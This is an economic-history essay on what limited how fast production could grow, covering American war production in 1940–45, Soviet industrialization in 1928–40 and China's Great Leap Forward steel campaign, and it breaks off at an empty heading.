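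His own index, by contrast, probably understates growth. It covers only about a quarter of industrial production and leaves out most finished goods, in a period when factories were putting far more work into each ton of metal. The true increase from 1939 to 1942 may well lie between 35 and 68 percent, but its position within that range is unknown.

Measures of national output have a similar problem, because they depend on how much a bomber is assumed to be worth. Field points out that B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, the whole price difference was growth in output, but if it was worth only two, part of the difference was inflation. The government was the only customer, so there was no market price to use instead.

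The American economy grew faster in 1942 than in any other year since 1930, but estimates of how fast depend on what one assumes about weapons prices. The War Production Board's figures show total output growing by 9 percent that year, about half the 18.9 percent in today's official series. They imply that prices for war goods and services were about 40 percent higher in 1942 than in 1939. Economists at the Commerce Department lacked good data and assumed that munitions prices had not changed, and the department's estimates from the time show growth of 19 percent. Repeating the Board's calculation with constant prices for everything military raises its figure from 9 to 18 percent.

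## What limited American war production

In 1940 the United States had plenty of idle workers and steel furnaces, but it was short of machine tools, the lathes, drills and milling machines that shape metal parts. Every new aircraft or tank factory needed them, and so did any toolmaker that wanted to expand. Over the next four years the main shortage shifted from machine tools to metals and components, then in some places to labor. By the end of 1943 the main limit on production of most weapons was how many the military still wanted.

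### Machine tools, then metals

Toolmakers more than doubled their sales in 1940, to over $400 million, but expanded their floor space by only 30 percent, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. By December their unfilled orders equaled about a year of production at full capacity. Most had resisted pressure to expand and preferred to ration their customers. Aircraft makers partly got around the tool shortage by buying parts from firms with tools to spare. Time's *Bottlenecks* gives the example of Borg-Warner, a car-parts supplier that was making 90 percent of the hydraulic and fuel pumps in American planes. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, machine tools were still almost the only goods being rationed, according to Field.

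In 1941, the American economy still had spare labor, but many key industries were already at capacity, according to *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41* (Gordon and Krenn, 2010). Carmakers could not get enough steel to meet demand, and the aircraft program took so much aluminum that makers of tea kettles and zippers went without.

In 1939 a board of businessmen told President Roosevelt that the country needed no more steel or aluminum capacity, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). An official steel report in 1941 assumed a national income of $80 billion that year. Time's *Good Humor Man* noted that senior officials already expected a higher income, and warned of a real steel shortage if they were right.

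The government first tried to manage shortages with priority ratings. A manufacturer had to finish A-1 orders before A-2 orders and other lower-rated ones. But no official wanted the blame for a late project, so officials gave A-1 ratings freely, and contractors passed them on to their suppliers. Once most orders had the top rating, a steel mill could no longer use it to decide which to fill first. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they had to add even higher ratings.

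In the summer and fall of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down briefly because materials had stopped arriving, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the wartime government. Some of the metal was in the wrong place. Certain shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the builders of escort ships needed it at once to fight submarines. Many programs also lacked components, such as valves, motors and bearings, more than they lacked metal. A supplier with too many top-rated orders had to fill them by date, so the navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship a year from launch while the army waited for equipment it needed urgently.

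### The feasibility dispute

Ordering too much can reduce output. If the army orders more tanks than industry can make, the tank factories hire workers and order steel and machinery for the full order. Their suppliers then try to expand too, which takes more steel and machinery. Soon many factories hold half-finished products, each missing a part that someone else has.

The War Production Board's Planning Committee, under the economist Robert Nathan, tried to work out how much was too much. Its research staff worked under Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting. They started from the income the whole economy could produce, and checked the military program against supplies of labor and raw materials. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the first results, from February 1942:

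| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | $105–110 billion | about $125 billion |
| Feasible munitions and war construction | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Military pay and subsistence, counted separately | $7 billion | $10 billion |

The minutes put scheduled production for 1942 at $47 billion. *Full Tide of War* gives $60 billion for the services' combined programs, which were still incomplete. Both figures were well above the estimate, but Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, at first decided to aim for the higher goal.

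By the fall the programs for 1943 had reached $115 billion, about $45 billion more than the planners thought possible. Nathan and Kuznets now argued that impossible goals were doing damage, because factories got ahead on easy items and fell behind on the hard ones needed with them. Their report infuriated General Brehon Somervell, the army's head of supply. According to HistoryNet, after two weeks of argument the military conceded that its goals should not be far above estimated maximum production. Nelson accepted a new system for allocating metals, with control shared by soldiers and civilians. With Roosevelt's backing, he also asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the whole program. The dispute also affected strategy, since a key decision on the size of the armed forces followed it, according to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001).

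The army had already been cutting its own program. Its target for 1942 was $62 billion in February, $38 billion in May and $31 billion on November 12. The last figure was close to what factories delivered, as would be expected of a target set seven weeks before the end of the year.

Industry produced about 10 percent more in 1942 than the economists had estimated. Their estimate was still good for an economy changing so quickly, and it was much closer to actual output than the services' plans were.

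### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The new system, the Controlled Materials Plan, rationed carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminum. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, announced it in November 1942. It drew partly on Britain's method of allocating steel, and worked as follows:

1. Each claimant agency, such as the army, the navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its program needed.
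2. The War Production Board compared these requests with the expected supply.
3. A committee of the Board divided the supply among the agencies.
4. The agencies cut their programs to fit.
5. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors. Every allotment had a number that identified the program and month and served as a ration ticket.
6. Contractors passed these numbers to their subcontractors along with their orders, until the numbers reached the mills, which supplied the metal.
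7. The mills reported their shipments to the Board.
8. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

Manufacturers that sold standard products to many customers got their allotments directly from the Board.

The planners controlled only a few metals because they expected orders for everything else to adjust to the supply of those metals. If the army had steel for only 1,000 tanks, it had no reason to order engines for 2,000. An earlier scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, had tried to allocate many more materials to each factory individually, which required more staff and information than the Board had.

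In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, while the War Production Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, possibly to keep pressure on the mills, but the agencies passed only 15.9 million on to their contractors. They passed on less copper than the country was producing.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff take these unused allotments as evidence that metal was no longer very scarce, since people seldom lose or ignore ration tickets for something they badly need. Some agencies may have held allotments back as an emergency reserve, which would suggest that metal was still scarce, but the production figures support Landon-Lane and Rockoff's reading. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October 1943 and steel in March 1944, and each then fell because customers ordered less.

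### Why the plan cannot explain the surge

The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. By then, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff show from monthly data, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Many historians have nonetheless credited the plan with rescuing war production, largely because annual figures show munitions output rising from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices.

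Statistical tests for changes in the trend show that total munitions output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up again in between, in February 1943, before even the trial began. The November 1942 announcement might have helped in advance, but firms that expected rationing also had a reason to hoard.

The plan may still have saved some metal or made factories more efficient. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. The plan could have added at most that much there, and longer production runs probably explain much of the gain.

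Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest instead that munitions arrived late because factories and weapons take time to build. They compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which the government offered good profits and firms hurried to earn them. Critics had faulted Alcoa, the dominant aluminum producer, for expanding too slowly before the war. Once federal contracts offered it large profits at little risk, Alcoa built new plants and tripled its output between 1941 and 1943.

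The monthly data are strong evidence against the plan as the main cause, but weaker evidence for the time-to-build view, because output would have followed much the same curve if managers had been clearing shortages one by one. Construction times do favor the time-to-build view. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found that spending on aircraft-plant buildings best predicted the floor space in use nine months later. A factory begun just after Pearl Harbor would therefore have been ready around September 1942, and its production workers would still have needed training.

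### Labor shortages and falling orders

Early in the mobilization, workers sometimes arrived faster than employers could hire them. When DuPont began building a gunpowder plant in southern Indiana, so many job seekers came that the nearby town grew from 800 people to 15,000, many of them without work or housing.

Workers became harder to find as unemployment disappeared. The War Manpower Commission classified local labor markets by how short of workers they were, and by 1944 officials were setting ceilings on how many people a plant could employ. In shipbuilding that year, shortages of skilled workers, capable managers and propulsion machinery limited output more than a shortage of steel did, according to the program's official historian, whom Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite.

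It is harder to show that labor limited war production as a whole. In the median airframe plant, the working week fell from nearly 50 hours in 1942 to about 45 in 1943, and plants would probably have kept hours long if labor had been the limit. Machinery was not the obvious limit either, since plants were using their capital at 52 percent of its round-the-clock potential at the end of 1942, and less after that. Rising productivity let them deliver more planes while easing the strain on labor and machinery.

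By then the military had less and less reason to want more output. Field dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943, and production of most categories of munitions peaked around the same time. Aircraft and ammunition peaked later, partly because of heavy losses and hard fighting in Europe. American industry could therefore have produced more than it did at the peak. The shortages of 1942 are better evidence of a physical limit, but they lasted only until new capacity opened and planners cut their programs.

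### Learning in the aircraft plants

Workers and managers usually need less labor per unit as they make more of a product, a pattern economists call learning by doing. Wartime aircraft plants are a classic example. But procurement officers gave more orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so the best plants built the most planes, and a simple comparison of plants can make this look like learning. Ilzetzki found that plants with more accumulated output had already been more productive over the previous 12 months.

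To separate cause from effect, he used monthly reports on 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Each plant recorded the hours that went into the last plane it delivered that month. He looked for changes in demand that did not depend on a plant's own performance. For a plant making bombers, he used the number of bombers built at all other plants. This number tracked demand because the military bought more bombers, fighters or transports according to the needs of the war.

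Each additional 1 percent of demand raised a plant's total factor productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. This estimate accounts for floor space and longer operating hours, and also accounting for investment in equipment changed it little. If the same relationship held for a doubling of orders, productivity would rise by about 26 percent, and the plant would still need about 59 percent more labor and capital to double its output.

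Plants that began the war with above-average use of their machinery gained about twice as much total factor productivity as other plants from the same increase in demand. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". The busy plants were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with assembly lines, and they outsourced about 10 percent of their production hours within six months of a rise in demand. They also limited absenteeism better. This suggests that a constraint observed at one moment can make the long-run limit look tighter than it is, because a shortage gives managers a reason to find a way around it.

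Experience and the scale of current production rose together, so the study cannot determine how much each contributed to the gain. It also compares plants with one another, so it cannot show whether manufacturing as a whole became more productive.

### Did the war make manufacturing more productive?

Robert Gordon, who also co-wrote the study of the 1941 shortages, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the great rise in American productivity in the middle of the twentieth century. According to the summary of his argument in *Productivity and progress* (Modica 2017), shortages of labor and materials forced firms to innovate, and the government built them new factories. Firms then kept what they had learned, because people do not forget how to make things efficiently.

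Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, or almost a fifth overall, and by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. He attributes the decline to the sudden change of products, the loss of imported materials, and the hoarding and stoppages that came with shortages.

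Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. Gordon's figures for the whole economy show TFP growing by 3.4 percent a year in the 1940s and 1.8 percent in the 1930s. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, objects that unemployment was still close to 15 percent in 1940. Productivity is usually low in a slump, so starting in 1940 attributes part of the recovery to the war. Measuring from 1941 and adjusting for the remaining unemployment, he gets 1.8 percent a year up to 1948 and 3.3 percent for 1929 to 1941. Even on his figures, productivity in the whole economy rose across the war years. It fell in manufacturing, which received most of the new plant.

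Comparing different weapons, such as the B-24 and the much costlier B-29, is harder. In the invented example below, a factory makes B-24s and then switches to B-29s. The figures show the labor and capital each plane takes, with the first B-24 set at 100.

| Plane | Inputs per plane | Inputs per B-24 equivalent, if a B-29 is worth three B-24s | Inputs per B-24 equivalent, if a B-29 is worth two B-24s |
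|---|---|---|---|
| First B-24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Last B-24 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First B-29 | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Last B-29 | 225 | 75 | 112.5 |

Inputs per plane fall by 30 percent during the B-24 run and 25 percent during the B-29 run, so learning looks rapid within each run. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, productivity rises by a third from the first B-24 to the last B-29. If it is worth only two, productivity falls by 11 percent, because switching to a more demanding plane raises inputs relative to output by more than the workers' learning reduces them. Weeks spent changing the tools would make the fall larger.

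Much of American manufacturing went through a similar switch in 1942. Kuznets estimated that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939, so a new tank factory could improve every month and still be less efficient than an old tractor factory.

This is why Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Ilzetzki follows each aircraft model separately and doesn't have to decide how many B-24s a B-29 is worth, while Field has to value everything manufacturers made.

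Field's estimate for 1941 to 1948 largely avoids this problem because it compares two peacetime years. But it counts government-built plant as useful capital in 1948, when some of it may have been suited only to making weapons. Excluding all the government-built plant would reduce the growth of capital from 6.75 to 3.9 percent a year. With Field's weight of 0.3 on capital, TFP would then fall by about 0.5 percent a year instead of 1.4. Errors in prices could matter for a decline that small, but the estimate would still not show the large gain in manufacturing that Gordon's argument implies.

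Field argues that most wartime learning did not last, because it applied to particular products that factories soon stopped making. They built 18,482 B-24 bombers during the war, but only 742 of the main heavy bomber that came later, the B-52. Ilzetzki found, however, that plants with high wartime output patented more over the following decade, though only if they had been short of capacity, so some of the knowledge may have lasted.

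## Soviet industrialization, 1928–1940

American war production relied heavily on existing factories. The Soviet Union had far fewer in 1928, and its government set out to turn a mostly rural economy into an industrial one. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) reports that the Soviet capital stock grew by 9 percent a year from 1928 to 1940, a rate at which it doubled in about eight years. Capital stocks grew faster in Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and China during their fastest decades.

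The 9 percent growth rate for capital is somewhat uncertain. Ofer explains in *Soviet Economic Growth* that Western researchers usually took capital figures directly from the official Soviet yearbook, which seemed less distorted than other official statistics. A group of British economists suspected that the investment data also contained hidden price increases. Allen's series for capital outside agriculture, at 1937 prices, gives nearly the same rate, 8.8 percent a year from 1928 to 1939.

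### How the state raised investment

Under the New Economic Policy (NEP) of the 1920s, peasants farmed for themselves and sold food on a market. The first five-year plan replaced this with central direction, a system that China copied in the 1950s. Investment rose from 8 percent of output in 1928 to over 20 percent in the mid-1930s. *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (Harrison, 2016) reports that household consumption fell from four-fifths of national spending in 1913 to barely more than half in 1940.

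An investment rate of 20 percent is well below the East Asian peaks, but it could still produce 9 percent growth because the Soviet Union began with so little capital relative to output. With 5 percent depreciation, growth at that rate requires a capital-output ratio (v) of about 1.4 under the identity g = s/v − δ. By Allen's figures, capital outside agriculture was worth about two-thirds of a year's output in 1928 and a full year's output in 1939.

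Planners also put a larger share of producer goods (machinery and construction) back into the industries that made them, so that a lathe, for example, helped to make more lathes instead of cloth. This share rose from about 7 percent in the 1920s to 23 percent by the mid-1930s, and a machine economy could raise it much further.

Factories received output targets and the bank credit to meet them, an arrangement economists call a soft budget constraint. Managers could therefore hire people who added less to output than they cost in wages. The country had many underemployed peasants, and this hiring put them to work.

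The state forced peasants into collective farms and took much of their harvest at low prices. Lower farm incomes, deportations and terror pushed people into the towns. The number of workers and employees in the whole economy rose from 11.6 million in 1928 to 22.9 million in 1932, according to *Trends in Soviet Capital Formation*.

The state exported grain to buy the foreign machines and designs it needed, just as world wheat prices were collapsing. Ofer's encyclopedia entry *Economic Growth, Soviet* describes heavy borrowing of foreign technology in this first decade. Soviet factories, for example, first made a version of the American Fordson tractor, then replaced it with an International model that was twice as heavy and powerful.

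### Growth under each plan

The first five-year plan ended in 1932 and the second in 1937, and the German invasion of 1941 cut the third short. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison 2000) collects index numbers from Soviet statisticians and Western economists, and the rates below are calculated from them.

| Annual growth | 1928–32 | 1932–37 | 1937–40 | 1928–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
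| Industrial output, official | 19% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Industrial output, Nutter | 9% | 15% | 4% | 10% |
| Industrial output, Moorsteen and Powell | 11% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| National income, official | 16% | 16% | 10% | 15% |
| National output, Moorsteen and Powell | 2% | 9% | 6% | 6% |

On the official figures, industrial output doubled every four and a half years. On the Western ones it took a little over seven.

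Moorsteen and Powell estimate that total output hardly grew during the first five-year plan, when the state was moving people and investment fastest. Harrison finds that about four-fifths of the rise in national income between 1913 and 1940 came in the four years from 1934 to 1937.

Output also lagged behind employment. Between 1928 and 1932 the industrial workforce doubled, from 3.9 to 8.0 million, but output rose by only 40 to 53 percent on the Western estimates. Some of the recruits had already been working in small workshops, so these figures exaggerate the increase in labor. But *Aggregative Growth Trends* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman 1962) gives a broader count that includes artisans, and it rose by 62 percent between 1928 and 1933. Over the second plan the industrial workforce grew by about a quarter, while output rose by 75 to 99 percent. The most likely explanation is that much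 of the first plan's labor went into plants that were unfinished, or whose crews were still learning to run them.

Growth also varied enormously between industries. The rates for 1937–40 below follow from Nutter and colleagues' rates for the two longer periods.

| Industry | Annual growth, 1928–37 | Doubling time, 1928–37 | Annual growth, 1937–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian machinery and equipment | 31% | 2.6 years | −11% |
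| Fuel and electricity | 18% | 4.2 years | 8% |
| Iron and steel | 17% | 4.4 years | 1% |
| Construction materials | 9% | 8.0 years | −1% |
| Consumer goods | 5.5% | 12.9 years | 3% |

Physical output also rose quickly. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that from 1928 to 1940 pig iron output rose 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine-tool output twentyfold. These increases imply average doubling times of 5.5, 3.8 and 2.8 years. Machine tools started from the smallest base, as aluminum and synthetic rubber did in wartime America.

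Growth after 1937 was even weaker than the tables show, because the 1940 figures include factories in the Baltic countries, about half of Poland and other territory that the Soviet Union had annexed. Nutter and colleagues estimated that the annexations added roughly 11 percent to industrial production, the average of estimates from 6 to 18 percent. Their index for all industry rose by only 12 percent from 1937 to 1940, so output within the old borders may not have grown at all.

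### Magnitogorsk

The steelworks at Magnitogorsk, beside a mountain of iron ore in the Urals, was the showpiece of the first five-year plan. In 1928 a Soviet delegation went to Cleveland to discuss the project with the engineering firm Arthur G. McKee. The model for the steelworks was US Steel's plant at Gary, Indiana, which had taken twelve years to build. Hundreds of foreign experts came to help.

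The early dates in this timeline come from *American engineers did not believe* (2023), an account by the Moscow museum Bunker 42. Most of the later dates come from the steelworks itself, as reported by UrBC in *Magnitogorsk Iron & Steel Works Turns 87* (2019) and in a 2018 report.

| Stage | Date | Months since large-scale construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Design work | May 1925 | – |
| Approval of the site | November 1926 | – |
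| Approval of the design | December 1928 | – |
| Start of large-scale construction | March 1929 | 0 |
| First pig iron | January 31, 1932 | 34 |
| Planned daily output from the first furnace | March 1932 | 36 |
| Start of the second furnace | June 1932 | 39 |
| First steel | July 1933 | 52 |
| First mill for rolling steel sections | August 1934 | 65 |

Magnitogorsk produced its first iron less than three years after construction began, which was fast for a remote site that still needed a railway at the start. But it produced no steel before the first five-year plan ended. A steelworks is a chain of plants, and this one took more than five years from the start of construction to roll its own sections. During that time, its cost already counted as investment.

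In March 1932, Stalin congratulated the workers at Magnitogorsk on the full operation of a furnace producing over a thousand tons of pig iron a day (Stalin 1932, *Magnitogorsk Iron and Steel Works Project, Magnitogorsk*). Reaching the planned rate of 1,037 tons a day within two months of the first iron was an achievement, but the furnace may not have sustained that rate all year. Even if it had, it would have produced about 380,000 tons. Soviet officials enlarged the contract four times, and the plant's capacity eventually exceeded four million tons.

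The remaining furnaces took much longer. According to Time, the sixth started on Christmas Day 1943 and was the second built since the war began, which leaves four from before the war. If all four were the same size as the first, they would have made about 1.5 million tons a year running constantly at the planned rate.

### How the choice of prices changes the answer

When some products grow much faster than others, measured total growth depends on the weight given to each. Statisticians base these weights on prices, and Soviet prices changed drastically in the 1930s. A hypothetical economy with two products shows how this affects measured growth.

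| Product | Output in 1928 | Output in 1937 | Price in 1928 | Price in 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10 | 100 | 20 rubles | 10 rubles |
| Cloth (bolts) | 800 | 960 | 1 ruble | 2 rubles |

At 1928 prices, the value of output almost triples, from 1,000 rubles in 1928 to 2,960 in 1937, an annual growth rate of 12.8 percent. At 1937 prices, the value of the same quantities rises 72 percent, from 1,700 to 2,920 rubles, or 6.2 percent a year.

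Abram Bergson estimated that the Soviet economy grew by 11.4 percent a year from 1928 to 1937 at 1928 prices, but by 4.9 percent at 1937 prices, as Ofer reports. The rates differ because machine output grew fastest as mass production made machines cheaper, and 1928 prices value that output at the older, higher prices. Output doubles in 6.4 years at the first rate and in 14.5 years at the second. Both rates are valid, and theory gives no reason to prefer either year's prices. But the higher rate is not comparable with another country's rate calculated at prices from the end of the period.

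The range of estimates is wider for machinery. Richard Moorsteen estimated that civilian machinery output rose 18-fold from 1928 to 1937 at 1928 prices, ninefold at 1937 prices and 5.5-fold at 1955 prices. Much of the difference comes from tractors and motor vehicles, whose prices fell by more than half while their share of machinery output rose from 1 to 37 percent. The Fisher index, a common compromise, is the geometric mean of the 1928-price and 1937-price results. Harrison calculates that it rose 13-fold.

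Official Soviet statistics also contained what economists call hidden inflation. Planners valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", but a product introduced in 1933 had no 1926/27 price. In the early years they often used its price from the first three months of manufacture, when production was small and expensive and general inflation had already raised costs. If a new tractor cost 6,000 rubles at first and 3,000 once mass production began, each one still counted as 6,000 rubles of output. Older goods kept their low 1926/27 values, though they now cost far more to make.

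Plan prices gave fast-growing industries too much weight. In 1937 heavy industry, defense and machine building made up 50 percent of industrial output at plan prices, but 35 percent at the prices factories charged. Western specialists who studied Soviet output figures generally did not think officials had simply invented them.

Officials also left small workshops out of the 1928 total for industrial output. Correcting for this, Harrison lowers the official increase in output between 1928 and 1937 from 4.5-fold to 3.7-fold. Nutter estimates a 2.8-fold increase, and Moorsteen and Powell estimate a 2.7-fold increase.

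Harrison argues against treating the lowest estimate as the safest. Nutter's machinery series covered fairly broad categories of product, so they missed much of the improvement when a better model replaced an old one. For machinery in this period, the corrected official figure is a tenfold increase, lower than Harrison's own 13-fold, because falling machinery prices cancelled out the usual exaggeration in official figures.

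### What slowed growth

Allen describes the Soviet Union of 1928 as short of capital and oversupplied with labor. If he is right, a shortage of workers was not limiting growth, yet capital still took eight years to double. This suggests that plentiful labor alone would not make a machine economy grow very fast. The comparison is imperfect, since Soviet recruits had to eat and most had to learn factory work, while robots could in principle copy one another's skills.

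The fall in output per worker during the first plan suggests that a lack of skilled workers seriously limited expansion. Construction may have been another limit, because the supply of building materials grew far more slowly than that of machines, and most machines need a building. Foreign exchange limited imports, because as wheat prices fell, the Soviet Union had to export more grain to buy each machine. Ofer also blames the pressure to catch up quickly with the West, which created bottlenecks throughout the economy.

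Agriculture then failed. In Allen's simulations, output, investment and consumption were lower in the mid-1930s with collectivization than without it. Collectivization raised output only later, after harvests had recovered and more peasants had moved to the towns.

After 1937 the main change was the shift to weapons production. From 1937 to 1940, Nutter's index of civilian industry rose by only 2 percent, even with the annexed factories, and output of civilian machinery fell by 30 percent. By Nutter and colleagues' rough estimates, hours worked in industry rose by about a third over the same period and output per hour fell by about a sixth, so a shortage of working time does not explain the weak civilian output. American manufacturers' output per hour also fell when they switched to unfamiliar weapons in 1942. Stalin's purges removed experienced managers and engineers in these years too,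 but the damage they did cannot be separated from the effects of rearmament in the production totals.

### The famine and the camps

State food policy and poor harvests led to a famine that killed millions of people between 1932 and 1934. Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* puts the food supply in 1932 at 2,022 calories per person a day, almost the same as the 2,030 of 1929, when there was no famine. Allen concludes that political decisions about how to distribute food caused the deaths. Collective farmers had to work for the collective for little or nothing and feed themselves from small plots. Harrison writes that when food ran short, they died while others went hungry.

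The state also sent millions of people to labor camps and penal colonies, some for breaking laws on work discipline or state property, and others because they belonged to a social or ethnic group that Stalin distrusted. It executed some and worked others to death.

Economists disagree about whether the survivors' living standards rose. Bergson found no rise in consumption per person during the 1930s, while Allen, using later data, found an increase of about a quarter. Even on Allen's figures, real wages fell in most urban jobs. Average consumption rose mainly because peasants moved to towns, where people consumed more.

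### Did growth require Stalin's methods?

Allen tested this with a model of about fifty equations that simulates the economy from 1928 to 1939 under different policies. He first assumed that employers hire only when it is profitable and that investment follows the pattern of the 1920s, then added Soviet policies one at a time.

| Policies in the simulation | Non-farm capital in 1939 | Annual growth of capital from 1928 | GDP in 1939 |
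|---|---|---|---|
| Market hiring, 1920s investment pattern | 163 | 1.6% | 241 |
| The same, with investment shifted to heavy industry | 259 | 6.0% | 290 |
| The same, with soft budgets | 318 | 8.0% | 348 |
| The same, with collectivization | 344 | 8.8% | 365 |
| What actually happened | 345 | 8.8% | 345 |

*Capital and GDP in billions of 1937 rubles.*

In the model, heavy industry and soft budgets account for nearly all the growth, and collectivization adds 5 percent to GDP. Even that gain is doubtful, because it amounts to 16 billion rubles and the full simulation misses actual GDP by 20 billion. With less investment in heavy industry, collectivization lowers GDP. Allen concludes that the same plans would have worked almost as well with the peasant farms and food markets of the NEP.

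He also concludes that rapid growth did not require imported machinery. The model is weaker evidence for this because it treats producer goods as a single sector, so it cannot show whether the Soviet Union could have made the machines it bought abroad or designed Magnitogorsk without Americans.

Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski compare Stalin's record with a continuation of the Tsarist economy. Their model has two sectors, farming and everything else. They estimate how far monopolies, barriers to moving and other distortions held back the economy from 1885 to 1913, and extend that trend to 1940. Then they work out what distortions a market economy would have needed to reproduce the Soviet results, which lets them compare the two systems in the same terms.

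In the Broadstreet interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev says the Soviet economy only slightly outperformed the Tsarist trend. Stalin moved labor into industry very effectively, but productivity in both farming and industry fell well below its earlier trend. The published paper, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, finds no evidence that a "Big Push", in which many industries expand together and create markets for one another, was a major driver of Soviet growth.

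In a simple illustration, Guriev calculates that if farming employed 87 percent of workers but produced 48 percent of output, moving a fifth of the workforce into other sectors would raise output by 69 percent. The gain depends heavily on farming's initial share of employment. In the group's 2012 slides, that share is 74 percent in 1928, which would reduce the gain to about 27 percent. Both calculations assume that the migrants would produce as much as existing industrial workers, which would require many more machines and buildings.

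Guriev and Allen each have a reasonable complaint about the other's model. Guriev objects that Allen fixed important quantities in advance, such as the division of capital between sectors, while his own group's model derives them. Allen's account of Tsarist Russia casts doubt on extending its growth to 1940, because over half of that growth came from larger harvests and from shipping and selling them during a temporary rise in wheat prices. *Imperial Russia was doing fine without the Soviets* disputes Allen's pessimism and points to heavy foreign investment and rapid growth before 1914. A reader of the Guriev interview raises the more basic objection that the same system created the power to move workers by command and damaged their incentives. If so, a model cannot keep that power while removing the damage.

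The two sides agree on collectivization. Guriev says the economy would have done substantially better if the NEP had continued. His group also estimates that without monopolies and barriers to new firms, the Tsarist economy would have produced about 50 percent more per person in 1940 than the Soviet Union did. Even this large gain would have added only about 3.4 percentage points to annual growth over the 12 years from 1928.

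## The Great Leap Forward, 1958–1962

The Great Leap Forward was a Chinese campaign to industrialize faster than the Soviet Union had, mainly by putting more people to work. It began in January 1958, when the Communist Party's newspaper called on the country to catch up with Britain within 15 years. According to Project Syndicate's *China's Excess-Capacity Nightmare* (2009), Mao Zedong expected steel output to rise from just over 5 million tons in 1957 to between 80 and 100 million in 1962. Output would have had to double every 14 or 15 months, close to the pace that Binder and Forethought expect of a machine economy. Steel output grew very fast for three years, then fell back almost to its starting level during a famine that killed more people than any other on record.

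### Steel targets and steel output

China made 5.35 million tons of steel in 1957. Its leaders kept raising the 1958 target, even after much of the year had passed.

| When leaders set the target | Steel target for 1958, million tons |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 6.1 |
| January 1958 | 6.2 |
| March | 7.0 |
| Early June | 8.2 |
| June 17 | 9.0 |
| June 19 | 11.0 |
| August | 10.7 |

The planning system pushed targets up. From early 1958, the central government set one target that it had to meet and a higher one that it hoped to meet. Provinces had to treat the higher figure as their minimum, and added a more ambitious target of their own. In August the leaders also set a target of 30 million tons for 1959.

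Few people were left to object to the party's plans. *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* (Wagner 2011), a history of the campaign's technology, describes how the party had demoted or fired engineers and economists who warned against them in 1957. When Mao asked the minister responsible for steel why output could not double, the minister hinted that it would be difficult and then agreed.

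Large steelworks took too long to build, so the government turned to small ones. In April 1958 it planned 13,000, and by mid-September it reported 350,000. Mao then urged peasants everywhere to make iron themselves. Their "backyard furnaces" were mud and brick structures that burned wood or coal and often melted down scrap metal.

A traditional furnace was harder to run than it looked, because its operator had to judge it by sound, smell and color, a skill that took a long apprenticeship. Most people with that experience lived in poor, isolated regions where ironmaking had never stopped. Charcoal furnaces also threatened the forests, and coal furnaces often produced iron with too much sulfur to turn into steel.

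In August 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai reported that modern plants had made 9.5 million tons of pig iron in 1958 and small furnaces about 4 million. His total left out another 4 to 5 million tons, about half of the small furnaces' output, which was useless for steelmaking and fit only for simple farm tools.

Wagner objects that most accounts treat all the small furnaces as backyard furnaces. The peasants' campaign lasted only a few months and failed almost completely, but some small industrial ironworks were useful. In a sample of 104 such ironworks, a ton of pig iron cost between 108 and 852 yuan. The average was 250 yuan, about five months of an industrial worker's pay.

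Reported steel output reached 18.45 million tons in 1960, according to *The Development of Mainland China's Steel Industry Since 1958* (1961). This was 3.45 times the 1957 figure, which implies average growth of 51 percent a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years. The CIA's *Communist China* gives a smaller increase for the major plants, which made two and a half times as much steel in 1960 as in 1957. Even if those plants had made all of China's steel in 1957, they would have made only about 13.4 million tons in 1960, so at least 5 million tons of the reported total must have come from smaller works or from exaggeration. Output at the major plants alone still had a doubling time of 2.3 years.

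*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that steel output fell abruptly in 1961 to near its level before the campaign. The whole economy shrank by more than a quarter that year.

### From false reports to famine

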